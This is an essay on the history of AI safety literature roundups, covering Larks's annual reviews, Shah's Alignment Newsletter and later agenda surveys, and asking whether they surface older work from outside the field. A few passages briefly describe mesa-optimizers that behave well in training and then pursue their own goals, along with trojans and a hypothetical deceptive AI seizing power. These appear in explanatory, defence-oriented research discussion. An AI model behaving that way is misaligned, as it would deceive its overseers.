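The complaint is mainly about a current dispute, not history. "Appears to avoid all known weaknesses" is a verdict on that dispute, and newcomers are the readers least able to tell that it's contested. A philosopher would notice that one side was missing, but a computer science student would more likely conclude that the matter was nearly settled, and either move on or start building on functional decision theory. Citing one defence of two-boxing would have been enough to warn newcomers.

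## The annual literature reviews with charity comparisons, 2016 to 2021

Every December from 2016 to 2021, Larks, a pseudonymous author who worked in finance, posted a long review of the year's AI safety research to the EA Forum. Larks wrote for people who had already decided to donate to reduce the risk from AI and wanted to know where to give. He compared his task to GiveWell's evaluations of global health charities and to a securities analyst's research on companies for investors.

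Larks admitted in the first review that the comparison has limits. GiveWell can estimate how many years of life a charity adds, and an analyst can look at profits, but nobody can measure how much a paper lowers the chance of a catastrophe. So he read the papers and used his judgement.

### Output, budgets and reserves

For each organization, Larks collected what its researchers had published over the past year, summarized and commented on many of the papers in a paragraph each, and weighed the total against the organization's budget. In 2017, for instance, he singled out the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small group that had published a great deal on about $117,000. By comparison, MIRI spent roughly $1.9 million that year.

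Larks also estimated how urgently each organization needed money, by dividing its cash and promised grants by its next annual budget. In 2021 AI Impacts had about $340,000 and planned to spend $650,000, so it could last half a year. MIRI had about $30 million, enough for roughly five years. Larks at first thought one year's reserves were plenty. A commenter replied in 2018 that with only that much, a charity with a single yearly fundraising drive would come close to bankruptcy every year, and Larks conceded that eighteen months might be more reasonable.

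Larks ended each review with his own donations, written in a simple cipher so that readers could make up their minds first. In 2016 he gave mainly to MIRI and to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new results secret by default. Larks had long admired MIRI's research, but he stopped donating to it because he could no longer see what it was producing.

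The reviews grew with the field. Six organizations had their own sections in 2017, seventeen in 2018 and thirty in 2021. By then Larks advised people not to read the review from start to finish, and he tagged each paper, for example with #Interpretability or #AgentFoundations, so that they could search by topic. *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review* praised him for drawing general conclusions about the field from the summaries, which is much harder than writing them. A year later, though, Larks reported that he was spending more time collecting scattered information and less on analysis.

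### Why older work seldom came in

A review of one year's output leaves out most antecedents, because they are older. Larks made occasional exceptions, such as adding a paper from May 2017 to the 2018 review because he thought he had missed it, but he generally kept to his dates. Anthropic's first publication missed the 2021 review by a day, so he held it over for the next one, which never appeared.

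He also sorted papers by organization, usually that of the first author, so the five papers tagged #AgentFoundations in 2021 are spread across four sections. Readers can easily collect them using the tag, but a tag only groups papers from the same year's review.

Sorting by organization could also make Larks miss research. A reader noticed that neither the 2020 nor the 2021 review mentioned infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy's theory of how an agent should act when the world is too complicated for any of its hypotheses to describe fully. Someone also pointed out in the comments that MIRI had listed it among its most interesting public work of 2020. Larks replied that, on reflection, it did seem to be affiliated with MIRI and perhaps belonged in the review.

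In infra-Bayesianism, an agent considers a set of probability distributions and chooses the action with the best worst case. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out a decision rule of this kind in 1989, and an entry could have mentioned it as a fairly close antecedent.

Larks chose papers for their relevance to existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. He covered only a sample of what interested him most from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group with a large academic output. He could include work by philosophers and economists at organizations on his list, but he had no reason to look for relevant papers by anyone else, however good.

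One of his criteria comes close to a test for reinvention. In 2016 he tried to judge how "replaceable" each paper was, meaning whether researchers with no interest in safety would have written it anyway. MIRI's agent foundations work did very well because he thought hardly anyone else would produce it. But critics of reinvention are concerned with whether outsiders have already done the work, and a paper could score perfectly on his criterion while repeating research from decades earlier.

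Larks acknowledged that the reviews didn't cover older research. In 2021 he sent readers who wanted to do technical work to an overview by Jacob Steinhardt, because it included research from before 2019 and was arranged by topic. He also recommended overviews by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, and by Everitt and colleagues, though the last was a few years old by then.

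Arranging a review by topic doesn't necessarily bring in older work either. In *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, which covers two of the same years, Rohin Shah treated posts as points in a network, linked closely related ones, and ordered them to show the connections. This makes it much easier to follow an argument from one post to the next. But the network consists mostly of work from those two years, and Shah marked links to earlier work with the date of that work.

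### Agent foundations in two of the reviews

The entries on agent foundations show how often Larks looked beyond the community anyway. In the 2021 review, five papers with their own paragraphs have the agent foundations tag. The 2018 review has no tags, so the count below uses its six entries on decision theory, reasoning about mathematics, or agency and optimization in the abstract. It leaves out designs for particular safe systems, though someone else might draw the line differently.

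| What Larks's entry contains | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| A connection to work outside the community | 1 | 1 |
| An outside name or theory, without a comparison | 2 | 0 |
| Neither | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 5 |

In the 2021 review, Larks makes the connection in the entry on Scott Garrabrant's finite factored sets, which one of Casper's commenters compared with causal representation learning. Larks introduces the framework as "an alternative to Judea Pearl's directed acyclic graph approach to causality". Pearl, a computer scientist, represents variables as points and draws arrows from causes to effects.

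Garrabrant starts from a set of possible outcomes instead. If you toss two coins, there are four possible outcomes, and you can identify any of them by answering two questions, how the first coin landed and how the second landed. These questions are the factors. The result of the first coin depends on one factor, while the number of heads depends on both. Garrabrant counts one variable as earlier than another if the factors it depends on are a subset of the other's, so the first coin comes before the number of heads. Larks says this might let people infer causes without the graph, which he thought felt "a bit like cheating". In a few sentences, he names the older approach, says how the new one differs and explains why it matters.

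Larks's 2018 review made a connection in the other direction, from philosophy to MIRI. Yang Liu and Huw Price, philosophers at Cambridge, had asked whether people can assign probabilities to their own choice while they are still making it. When Larks reviewed an earlier paper of theirs in 2017, he wasn't sure what it had to do with AI safety. A year later he suggested the link was MIRI's "5-10 problem".

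In this problem, an agent chooses between $5 and $10 by looking for proofs about what would follow from each choice. Suppose it proves that it will take the $5. Then the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true in formal logic, because any "if" statement with a false first half is true. So the agent takes the $5, which makes the proof's conclusion correct. Philosophers and MIRI researchers were both asking how an agent should think about a choice it hasn't yet made, and Larks was well placed to notice the overlap because he read both groups' work.

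Two more entries from 2018 contain an outside name or theory. Larks describes how Caspar Oesterheld worked out which kinds of reinforcement learner follow causal decision theory and which follow evidential, but doesn't discuss the philosophers who developed these theories. In the other entry, Goodhart's name appears only in the title of a paper on his law.

The entry on *Embedded Agency* is more typical. In this series of posts, Abram Demski and Garrabrant explain the difficulties of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about and so can't hold a complete model of it. Larks found the series very intuitive but warned that "little of it will be new" to people who had worked through MIRI's earlier writing. He judged its novelty only against MIRI's own work.

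He had done the same in 2017 with the functional decision theory paper, which he considered mostly a new explanation of ideas already familiar from MIRI and LessWrong. That view is compatible with Schwarz's complaint about how the paper treated the philosophical literature, but only the complaint would lead a reader to that literature.

Larks's comment on *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, a 2021 post by the independent researcher John Wentworth, is more revealing. Suppose an agent assigns utility u(x) to each outcome x, and define a probability p(x) proportional to 2^u(x). The ideal code for these probabilities uses −log₂ p(x) bits to describe x, which equals a constant minus u(x). Each extra unit of utility therefore shortens the description by one bit, so an agent that maximizes expected utility also minimizes the expected number of bits needed to describe the world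 in that code.

Larks wrote that the idea was obvious once he had read it, and that he could no longer tell whether it had been obvious before. The older literature would have been a better guide than his memory, because researchers in control theory and reinforcement learning had for years turned rewards into probabilities by the same exponential step. Sergey Levine had reviewed their work in 2018. Their methods often include an extra term that favours varied behaviour, so the results aren't identical, but they are close enough that a reader of either work would want to know about the other.

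A summary can also omit a connection made in the original paper. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied an AI whose goal includes only some of the things people value, and which uses up the others because resources are limited. They presented this as a kind of principal-agent problem, but Larks's summary doesn't mention that connection.

### Connections from economics

Outside this sample, Larks's best connections are to economics, which he presumably knew from his work. In 2018 he reviewed a paper by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke on "indifference" methods, which are meant to stop an agent from trying to influence a particular event, such as a check on its behaviour. Larks thought their example had a simpler solution, from Gary Becker's economics of crime. If inspectors catch only one offence in ten, a fine of ten times the harm deters as much as a fine equal to the harm would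 if they caught every offence. He then pointed out that Becker's solution fails if you don't know the chance of detection in advance.

The 2017 entry on a paper by Critch, then at MIRI, is better still. The paper is about two parties with different beliefs who want to build an AI together and must agree on how it should weigh their goals. Larks called the result a generalization of a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, in which a group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. In Critch's version, the weights change as the AI learns. Suppose both parties start with equal weight, and the first thinks there is an 80% chance of rain while the second thinks 20%. If it rains, the AI from then on gives the first party's goals four times as much weight as the second's. Each party accepts this because it gains influence in the futures it considers likely in exchange for losing influence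 in the others.

Larks thought this conclusion counted against one of the assumptions, that each party should judge the deal by its current beliefs. He would want an AI that knew more than he did to use its knowledge on his behalf rather than ignore him for having been wrong. Critch might reply that the other party has no reason to be so generous. Larks acknowledged that the arrangement might suit well-informed countries trying to avoid an arms race.

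In a 2021 forum post, Critch described futures in which competition forces AI companies to give up safety until humanity dies out. Larks objected that, in standard economics, perfect competition is very good for consumers, and that firms under such pressure couldn't afford fortified compounds or a war with their customers. He suggested that the underlying problem might be insecure property rights, in which case the remedy could resemble a carbon tax.

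Such connections depended on what Larks happened to know and how much time he had. When he reviewed Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield's 2018 paper on contracts and alignment, he thought safety researchers already appreciated most of the lessons it drew from the principal-agent literature. He was more interested in its discussion of a 1997 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, but wrote that he hadn't really understood it or had time to look into it.

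### Peer review and the word "mesa"

In 2018 Larks complained that money and respectability had brought many weak papers into the field, including a lot he summed up as "just use ML to learn ethics". He thought peer review was "extremely bad at dealing with this issue". Most researchers ignored such papers, which took little effort and offended nobody but left newcomers to work out for themselves which papers to skip. Several times Larks had met people he respected who admired work he considered worthless, and he had learned only by chance that others considered work he admired worthless.

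He nevertheless decided to stay silent too, partly because, as he put it in 2021, he disliked conflict. This limits how well a roundup can expose reinvention. Telling authors that an economist published their idea decades ago is a criticism, so a reviewer who leaves out bad papers to avoid a quarrel will probably leave out some reinventions too. Readers also can't tell whether a missing paper was bad, irrelevant or just unread.

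His other complaint about academic publishing, in 2021, concerned *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda. An Alignment Forum post made clear that the paper was about mesa-optimizers. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that has become an optimizer, with a goal that may differ from the one its developers intended. It might behave well in training and pursue its own goal later.

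The paper describes a program that learns to imitate a human teacher. The program keeps several models of the teacher that fit what it has seen so far, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it. Suppose one model gives 70% to the first of two actions and 30% to the second, while another gives 50% to each. The program takes the first action with probability 50% and the second with probability 30%. The remaining 20% of the time, it asks the teacher what to do.

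Suppose that one of the models is a mesa-optimizer that would do harm given the chance. It can give a harmful action a high probability, but the program always uses the lowest probability that any of the models gives. As long as an accurate model of the teacher is also in the set, the harmful action is no more likely than if the teacher were in charge. Larks called the paper excellent, though he wasn't convinced that the set would include an accurate model.

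But Larks noted that the paper "literally does not include the string 'mesa' at all", which made its significance much harder to understand. He guessed that academic reviewers might have been the reason. A specialist in imitation learning could read the paper without finding out that people on the forum were discussing the same problem under another name, and someone who searched the academic literature for "mesa-optimizer" wouldn't find the paper. Both could learn of the connection from Larks's entry.

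Here academic authors left out the forum's name for an idea, which is the reverse of the usual complaint about relabelling. Larks had recorded a similar link in 2016, when Tom Everitt and others published a formal analysis of when an agent would want to change its own goals. He recognized it as a rigorous version of the LessWrong saying that Gandhi would not want to want to murder. In both cases he connected a forum idea with a later academic paper, which helps readers who know only one of them but doesn't show whether anyone had the idea before the forum did.

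### Readers and the end of the series

Readers valued the reviews as an index. One said the first review was useful even to non-donors who just wanted an overview of the research. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the series "one of the most comprehensive bibliographies for AI Alignment research" and had used it several times. The site's editors repeated his praise when they featured the 2021 review. Shah, who wrote a weekly newsletter on alignment, said that each review reminded him how much his newsletter left out.

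Larks did not write a review for 2022. A reader who asked for one said newer surveys of who was working on what were great, but less helpful for deciding where to give. Larks later explained that the reviews had become "a huge amount of somewhat painful work" and that he had never known how many people they helped. The reviews had received a lot of karma, but so had many posts that took far less effort, and he had little other feedback.

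Someone from Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, offered to pay for reports on 2022 and 2023. In the same discussion, a commenter asked whether any donors had used the earlier reviews. Larks replied that some had, though he sometimes heard about it years afterwards. He said the highlight was probably a mention by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, but he didn't know of anything Suleyman had done as a result.

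## The Alignment Newsletter, 2018 to 2022

Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter summarized research weekly for researchers, unlike Larks's annual reviews for donors. In early 2018 Shah was a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where someone suggested that members take turns finding and sharing new papers. Shah already collected papers for his own notes, so he offered to do it for everyone. After testing the format on colleagues for almost two months, he sent the first public issue on 9 April 2018 to himself and one test recipient. A week later he had 141 subscribers.

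### How an issue worked

Most entries had a summary and the reviewer's opinion. The summary contained only claims that the work's authors would agree with, and Shah often let them check it. Shah thought opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature, because authors naturally think their ideas are important, and a reader from another subfield needs a judgement from someone who didn't do the work.

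Shah sorted the entries under headings such as "Learning human intent" and "Forecasting", and put a few highlights at the top. He chose pieces that most technical alignment researchers would benefit from reading, which weren't always the best ones. An excellent paper on practical tricks for training a model on human feedback might not qualify, since many researchers never train models that way.

Shah also copied every summary into a public spreadsheet. In 2019 he told readers to think of him as someone who maintains a giant spreadsheet of alignment papers and incidentally emails out a list of the changes each week. Anyone who came across a paper could search the spreadsheet for its summary. Shah did this himself a couple of times a week, sometimes for literature reviews, but he expected the spreadsheet to be less useful to people who hadn't built it.

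He published figures after one year and again after three. The last two rows are calculated from his percentages.

| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Typical share who opened an issue | just over 50% | about 39% |
| Typical share who clicked a link | 10–15% | about 4% |
| People who opened an issue | about 450 | about 950 |
| People who clicked a link | about 90–130 | about 100 |

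The number of people who opened an issue doubled, but the number who went on to read something else hardly changed. Shah wasn't worried, partly because he had switched from advertising papers in his summaries to explaining them, so readers had less need of the originals. This saves readers time, but those who stop at the summary don't see the paper's references, where authors usually credit earlier work.

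By 2019, each issue took 15 to 20 hours of work. Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks, two researchers who had joined as contributors, did two to five of those hours. Shah estimated that he had spent 700 to 800 hours on the first year's issues, about half of which he would have spent reading and summarizing papers anyway.

### What Shah thought it was for

Shah's best guess in 2019 was that most of the newsletter's value came from widening the range of fields each technical researcher follows. Someone who works on reward learning, for example, would hear about interpretability without looking for it. But he thought it "entirely possible" that the newsletter did not do this at all, in which case the only benefit was to his reputation. If so, he wrote, it would not be worth his time.

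He had little evidence either way. Apart from one colleague, someone commented on the content about once every three or four weeks. He thought this was most likely because he told readers things they didn't know but agreed with as soon as they heard them, and he worried that people don't learn much that way. He was still as uncertain in 2021.

Readers who did respond were grateful. One wrote that without the newsletter they wouldn't know how to find all the relevant new papers and posts. In a 2021 survey with 66 responses, readers rated the whole newsletter 4.47 out of 5, the ordinary summaries 4.27 and the opinions 3.95. The most common comment was that it helped people keep up with the field, especially with articles that weren't on the Alignment Forum. This is good evidence that the newsletter worked as an index, at least for the readers who chose to answer. Nobody seems to have asked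 readers whether an issue had ever led them to older research.

The newsletter may have done more to bring alignment research to outsiders. In 2019, Shah looked up 25 randomly chosen subscribers. Six belonged to the existential-risk community or were AI researchers sympathetic to it, and another six were researchers with no obvious public interest in existential risk. He was surprised that this second group found the newsletter useful, since he wrote for people who already knew the jargon.

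### What it left out

Shah would have liked the spreadsheet to be a fairly comprehensive database of AI safety research, but he said that it had no content from before 2018 and that he often skipped good work in agent foundations because he found it hard to understand. Both gaps made the spreadsheet less useful for avoiding reinvention.

Issue 94 of the Alignment Newsletter, from 2020, has an example of the second gap. Its "Agent foundations" section has one entry, Jessica Taylor's post "Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals", with no summary or opinion, so a reader would have learned from the newsletter only that the post existed. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if a fixed calculation, such as the one an agent uses to decide, had a different result. Functional decision theory depends on such claims, and philosophers have long debated whether an "if" statement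 can be meaningfully true or false when its first half is impossible.

Shah could explain such work well when he understood it. In early 2021 he said that a podcast interview with Vanessa Kosoy had finally helped him understand her infra-Bayesianism well enough to summarize it.

Shah also had trouble finding academic papers. By 2019 his main source, the preprint recommendation site Arxiv Sanity, was barely working for him, and his Twitter feed kept showing controversy instead of research. He considered summarizing whatever academic papers interested him, even if they weren't recent. A reader on the EA Forum suggested covering important older material by using a new paper as an opportunity to describe the state of its whole topic, as a literature review does. Shah replied that he had recently started doing this occasionally.

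By 2021 his views had settled and he had become more selective, choosing articles partly by how well they agreed with his own understanding of alignment. He warned that other researchers would pick quite a different set, especially of academic articles, and told readers not to treat inclusion as a judgment of anyone's work.

Shah explained in issue 149 that, to qualify for the newsletter, an article had to contain something conceptually new that he hadn't already sent out, with decent evidence that it was true or useful. He judged novelty against the newsletter's own back issues, so an old idea under a new name would pass. Under this policy, he declined to summarize a literature review on "impact regularization" (penalizing an AI for side effects) because the newsletter had already covered almost all the ideas in it.

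Like Larks, Shah avoided strong criticism. He raised his disagreements in forum comments, emails and conversations, and he thought this was fine because intellectual progress didn't need to happen in a newsletter. One reader thought the policy was sensible but said it made them less likely to comment, since there was rarely anything that urgently needed correcting.

### Information cascades

Nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, and Shah took seriously the risk that they might all pick up the same belief from it, then grow too confident in that belief because everyone else seemed to agree.

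Economists call a related process an information cascade, and gave it a mathematical form in 1992. Suppose people decide one after another whether a theory is true. Each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, and can see what the earlier people decided. The first person follows her clue. The second person follows his too, because even if the two clues disagree, the evidence is balanced and he goes with his own. If they both decide that the theory is true, the third person does too, even if her clue indicates that it's false, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position. There is a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) that the first two clues are both wrong in this way, and then everyone decides wrongly, no matter how many people there are.

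Shah's case differs slightly because his readers all hear from one person at once instead of watching one another in turn. But the danger is the same if they count each other's agreement as independent evidence.

He was not too worried. He argued that the newsletter contained so much that a single idea was unlikely to stick with everyone, so only big ideas he repeated often could cause trouble. His best example of such an idea was his general opposition to the view of AI risk associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but that view was still common among researchers after a year of his opinions. He also said he would be surprised if experienced researchers adopted a whole way of thinking just because their colleagues had.

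A commenter added that the opinions were clearly labelled as opinions, so readers would know to question them. Shah pointed out that people also know to question journalism and still believe what journalists write. He worried mainly about researchers reading outside their own area. The commenter also made a better suggestion, that two contributors could write separate opinions on the same paper to show readers that it was open to dispute.

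Shah's reasons are fairly convincing for big, contested ideas, but they do less to rule out small mistakes that nobody has a reason to check, such as wrongly thinking an idea is new. The risk of such mistakes probably grew after 2019, when he began to choose articles partly because he agreed with them.

### What four issues contained

The table below counts the highlights and the technical alignment entries in four issues from 2020 to 2022. It leaves out policy, news, job advertisements, the section on other progress in AI, and Shah's statement of his own policy in issue 149. The last row counts entries whose summary or opinion connects the work to an idea from outside AI.

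| Kind of work | #94 (2020) | #105 (2020) | #149 (2021) | #173 (2022) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts, other web pages and talks | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| Papers on alignment or the risks of AI | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Other machine learning papers | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Work from another field | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All entries | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| Connected with an outside idea | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

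Four issues out of 173 are a small sample, and some entries could go in a different row. Still, nearly half of the entries are papers or other work from outside the forums, so a forum reader would have found a good deal of machine learning in them but little work from other fields.

The three connections are all brief. One is in the entry for David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, the only work in the sample from another field, economics. Nicholas Joseph, another contributor, explained that Roodman had extended a standard economic model by letting people reinvest what they produce in better technology, which makes growth accelerate. Another is in a summary of a forum post that applied two models of scientific competition to AI. In one model, research groups race to make a discovery. Sharing information speeds up the discovery, so every group has a reason to share as long as sharing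 doesn't change anyone's chance of winning. The post's author inferred that AI developers might share safety research but keep secret the research that makes their systems more powerful. Neither entry identifies who developed the older models.

Shah made the third connection himself, in issue 105, in his opinion on a post by John Wentworth about abstraction. An abstraction here is a simplified description that still allows good predictions. For example, the temperature, volume and amount of a gas are enough to predict how hard it will push on a piston, without knowing the position of every molecule. Wentworth proposed that a good summary keeps only the information that matters far away. If X and Y are two distant parts of the world, with summaries f(X) and g(Y), then X and Y should be independent once both summaries are known, so the summaries have to capture any influence between them.

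Shah wrote that this "corresponds neatly to the principle of encapsulation in software design". Under encapsulation, a programmer divides a program into modules and lets each one use the others only through a fixed interface. If a calendar app gets the time from a clock module this way, someone can rewrite the clock without changing the calendar. The interface corresponds to Wentworth's summary, but programmers impose encapsulation on a program, while Wentworth wanted to know which summaries the world already makes possible. Shah noted that real abstractions would satisfy the condition only approximately. Programmers call these "leaky abstractions" and have a lot of experience of what goes wrong when someone relies on one.

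Statistics has a closer antecedent, which Shah didn't mention. In 1922 R. A. Fisher defined a sufficient statistic as a summary of data that keeps all the information the data contain about an unknown quantity. If you toss a coin 100 times to find out how biased it is, the number of heads is sufficient, and you can ignore the order. In Shah's summary, Wentworth's simplest map of a detailed situation L stores P(Q | L), the probability of each answer Q someone might want. Situations that give the same probabilities get the same map. This is essentially what statisticians call a minimal sufficient statistic, with Q in place of the unknown bias.

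The connection is useful because statisticians have proved theorems about when short summaries exist. The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, from the 1930s, shows that under some technical conditions, a summary can stay the same size as independent data accumulate only for certain families of probability distributions. Wentworth later used this older result and tried to generalize it, but the newsletter was not responsible for that.

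In the same issue, Shah was less careful about *The ground of optimization*, a post by Alex Flint. Flint defined an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, even if something knocks it off course. A growing tree qualifies because it recovers if you cut off a branch. Shah thought the definition was "significantly better than any previous attempt to ground optimization", but he compared it only with earlier alignment work, including his own.

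The philosopher Ernest Nagel had offered a similar account of goal-directed systems, such as a body that keeps its temperature steady when the weather changes, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), drawing on earlier work in biology and cybernetics. Critics objected that a pendulum also returns to rest after a push, and nobody thinks it has a goal. Nagel answered that the parts of a goal-directed system must be able to vary independently, whereas a pendulum's position fixes the force on it. The definition in Shah's summary has the same problem, since a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl fits it. Flint may accept that the marble is an optimizer, as he wasn't defining goals. But anyone who wants to use his definition to identify dangerous AI systems needs a way to exclude cases like the marble, and Nagel's answer is an obvious place to start.

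Shah was much better at connecting new alignment research to earlier alignment research. In the eight entries counted from issue 105, he and his contributors referred readers to earlier issues nine times. Issue 173 shows how well he could do this when he knew the earlier work. In an entry on a 2022 DeepMind paper about how to spend a fixed amount of computing power when training a language model, Shah explained that an earlier paper had recommended putting most of any increase into a bigger model, so a developer with ten times the computing power should train a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much data. The new estimate was about 3.2 times for each. Shah then discussed what the change implied for forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive. This was a thorough mapping, but the earlier paper was only two years old and came from the same field.

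Authors and readers sometimes supplied connections that Shah had missed. In issue 148 he summarized a post about ways an agent can represent the world. In a "dynamic" representation, the agent has beliefs about the present state and how it changes, while in a "static" one, it has beliefs about whole histories. A commenter compared this distinction with the A and B theories of time in philosophy. On the A theory, the present is special and time really passes, while on the B theory, events are only earlier or later than one another. The resemblance is loose, but Shah might have collected more such connections if he had regularly asked the newsletter's thousands of educated readers where they had seen an idea before.

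### An older book on safety

Shah sometimes covered subjects outside alignment research. The issue list in *Alignment Newsletter* (Shah, 2018) includes issues on how principal-agent economics relates to AI risk, the intellectual roots of AI, and theories of economic growth. In issue 112, from 2020, he summarized *Engineering a Safer World*, a book then several years old by Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at MIT who studies accidents in complex systems. Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher at OpenAI, had recommended it to him.

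Leveson argues that engineers too often treat safety as a matter of preventing parts from failing. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the sensors in its legs gave a brief signal when the legs unfolded, and the software registered this as a touchdown and switched off the engines while the lander was still in the air. The sensors were known to behave this way and the software followed its written requirements, so the accident came from how the parts worked together rather than from a broken part.

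She therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers should decide which states a system must never enter, then check whether everyone and everything that controls the system, from software to managers and regulators, has the information and authority to prevent those states. They ask whether each action a controller can take would be dangerous if taken, omitted, mistimed, stopped too soon or continued too long. Switching off the lander's engines before it reached the ground would be disastrous, so its engineers would have had to ask how the software could be mistaken about where the lander was.

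Alignment researchers have a similar worry about AI systems that do exactly what their designers specified, with terrible results. Leveson's lander only followed a bad rule, though, whereas a capable AI might look for ways around a good one. Her method would still help with the human part of the problem, such as who at a company can stop a training run and what they would need to know to stop it in time.

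Readers had mixed reactions to the book. A commenter on the issue doubted that Leveson's criticisms applied to any but very outdated safety practice, and thought she went into too much detail for alignment researchers. Two years later, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence (2022)*, a handbook chapter built around her work, reported that neither research on AI systems nor policy proposals had incorporated its lessons. That judgement covers the whole of AI, so it is weak evidence about a few thousand newsletter subscribers. When a later LessWrong post, *Engineering a safer world risk modelling and safety*, introduced the book again, a commenter welcomed it, having hoped "for years" that someone would take up these methods. Shah's summary evidently hadn't led to much work of that kind, or at least none that this commenter had noticed.

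### The end of the newsletter and what came after

The *Alignment Newsletter* had more than 2,600 subscribers in May 2022, according to its EA Forum page, but Shah had not sent an issue for months. In July he apologized in issue 172, which contained only announcements and job advertisements. He wrote that he had been busy and also "a bit tired of writing it", and that he meant to start again, though not necessarily every week. Issue 173, the last in his list, followed that month, and Shah released the audio version on the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* on 21 July.

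Other people were writing newsletters by then. On *Newsletters*, a LessWrong topic page, Multicore and Shah had described Shah's as the site's most prolific. The posts collected there also include Quintin Pope's roundups of alignment papers and the *ML Safety Newsletter*, which Dan Hendrycks started. One issue of the *ML Safety Newsletter* covered interpretability, ways to use law to inform alignment, and what happens when an AI optimizes an imperfect measure of its goal. Hendrycks also directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that publishes the *AI Safety Newsletter* for readers without a technical background. That newsletter mostly covers companies, governments and new AI systems, so it helps people follow events but doesn't replace Shah's weekly guide to research.

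*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a more direct successor to the spreadsheet, a searchable database that a forum author built with Anthropic's model Claude. Claude first found about 350 safety papers. The author then gathered some 8,000 papers that cited at least three of those, and Claude read, summarized and tagged the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classified as being about AI safety. The database is not limited by one person's reading time, as Shah's work was, but the author warns that blog posts are underrepresented.

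The method looks for papers that cite safety research, so it isn't suited to finding antecedents like Fisher and Nagel, who could not have cited any. To find them, Claude would have to follow references backwards, from safety papers to the older works they cite. Even then it would miss any antecedent that no safety researcher had cited, and in a true case of reinvention one would expect no such citation.

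## Surveys of research agendas, 2022 to 2026

In the summer of 2022, as Shah's newsletter was coming to an end, Thomas Larsen was on a training programme for alignment researchers, mentored by John Wentworth. He and Eli Lifland spent about 75 hours writing *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, because they knew of no good source that explained this. This kind of post, an agenda survey, describes lines of research rather than single papers, so that readers can find out which groups exist and how each hopes to make AI safer.

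### The 2022 overview

Larsen and Lifland begin with a table of 24 approaches, from one person's summer project to the alignment teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. They then describe the approaches and give frank opinions of them. For example, Larsen gave "logic/mathy/decision theory stuff" a less than 10% chance of helping to align AGI. A newcomer who believed him would have had little reason to look up what philosophers had written on these subjects.

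They warned that they weren't familiar with most academic alignment work and had included only a few academics. They hoped readers would correct them, and cited Cunningham's law, the joke that the best way to get a right answer online is to post a wrong one. This worked well for researchers who read the forum. For example, Larsen rewrote the entry on the Center for AI Safety after one of its employees commented. But an economist who had anticipated one of the 24 approaches in the 1950s was unlikely to be alive and reading the forum to point this out.

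Older work would fit naturally in the entry on Aligned AI, Stuart Armstrong's group. Suppose a program learns to tell lions from huskies using photographs in which every lion is in a desert and every husky is in snow. The program can't tell from the photographs whether to classify by the animal or the background. Armstrong's group planned to find all the rules that fit the training data and then pick a safe one. Larsen connects this with "distributional shift", the standard machine learning term for situations that differ from the training data.

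He could have been more specific. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a program on photos of wolves in snow and huskies without snow, and showed that the program was detecting snow. In early 2022 Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn published a method with nearly the same two steps as Armstrong's plan. They trained several classifiers to agree on the training data and disagree on new data, then used a few extra labels to choose between them.

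Another entry, on the Center for AI Safety's competition to detect trojans, makes a better connection. Larsen explains that an attacker might plant a trojan by tampering with only 300 of 3 million training examples, after which the model behaves normally until it meets a hidden trigger. He compares this with a deceptive AI that behaves well until it has a chance to seize power. He also worries that contestants will find tricks that work on today's trojans but not on AGI. This worry is reasonable because a deceptive AI could choose when to act instead of waiting for a trigger that an attacker set in advance.

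### The shallow reviews

The first of three "shallow reviews" came out in 2023. One of its authors, who signs as Gavin, came closer than anyone else who wrote these surveys to stating the problem of relabelling. He complained that existing maps of the field were mostly too old to be useful, and that people had no shared knowledge of what others had abandoned, "what is renamed, what relates to what".

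But he also called the review mostly "just a big index". It included any agenda he had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on. He hadn't sought out the many academics who don't describe their work as alignment. Unlike Larks, he wasn't writing mainly for donors.

Gavin recorded some alternative names, such as "high-level interpretability" for concept-based interpretability. His entry on causal abstractions opens by citing Wentworth's 2020 work. A causal abstraction is a simpler causal model of what a neural network computes, with irrelevant details left out. In 2017, Paul Rubenstein and colleagues had defined what makes one causal model a consistent simplification of another, and Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern refined the definition in 2019. A reader who followed only the reference to Wentworth could miss this earlier work.

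The second review was *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, by technicalities, Stag and colleagues (the first two names are usernames). It had about 300 links, up from 200 the year before. The third, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, has about 800 and covers the year to 30 November 2025. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by 5 December 2026, though the 2025 edition also came out in December. When a reader offered to help with future editions, one of the authors replied that they were thinking of updating the review continuously instead of once a year.

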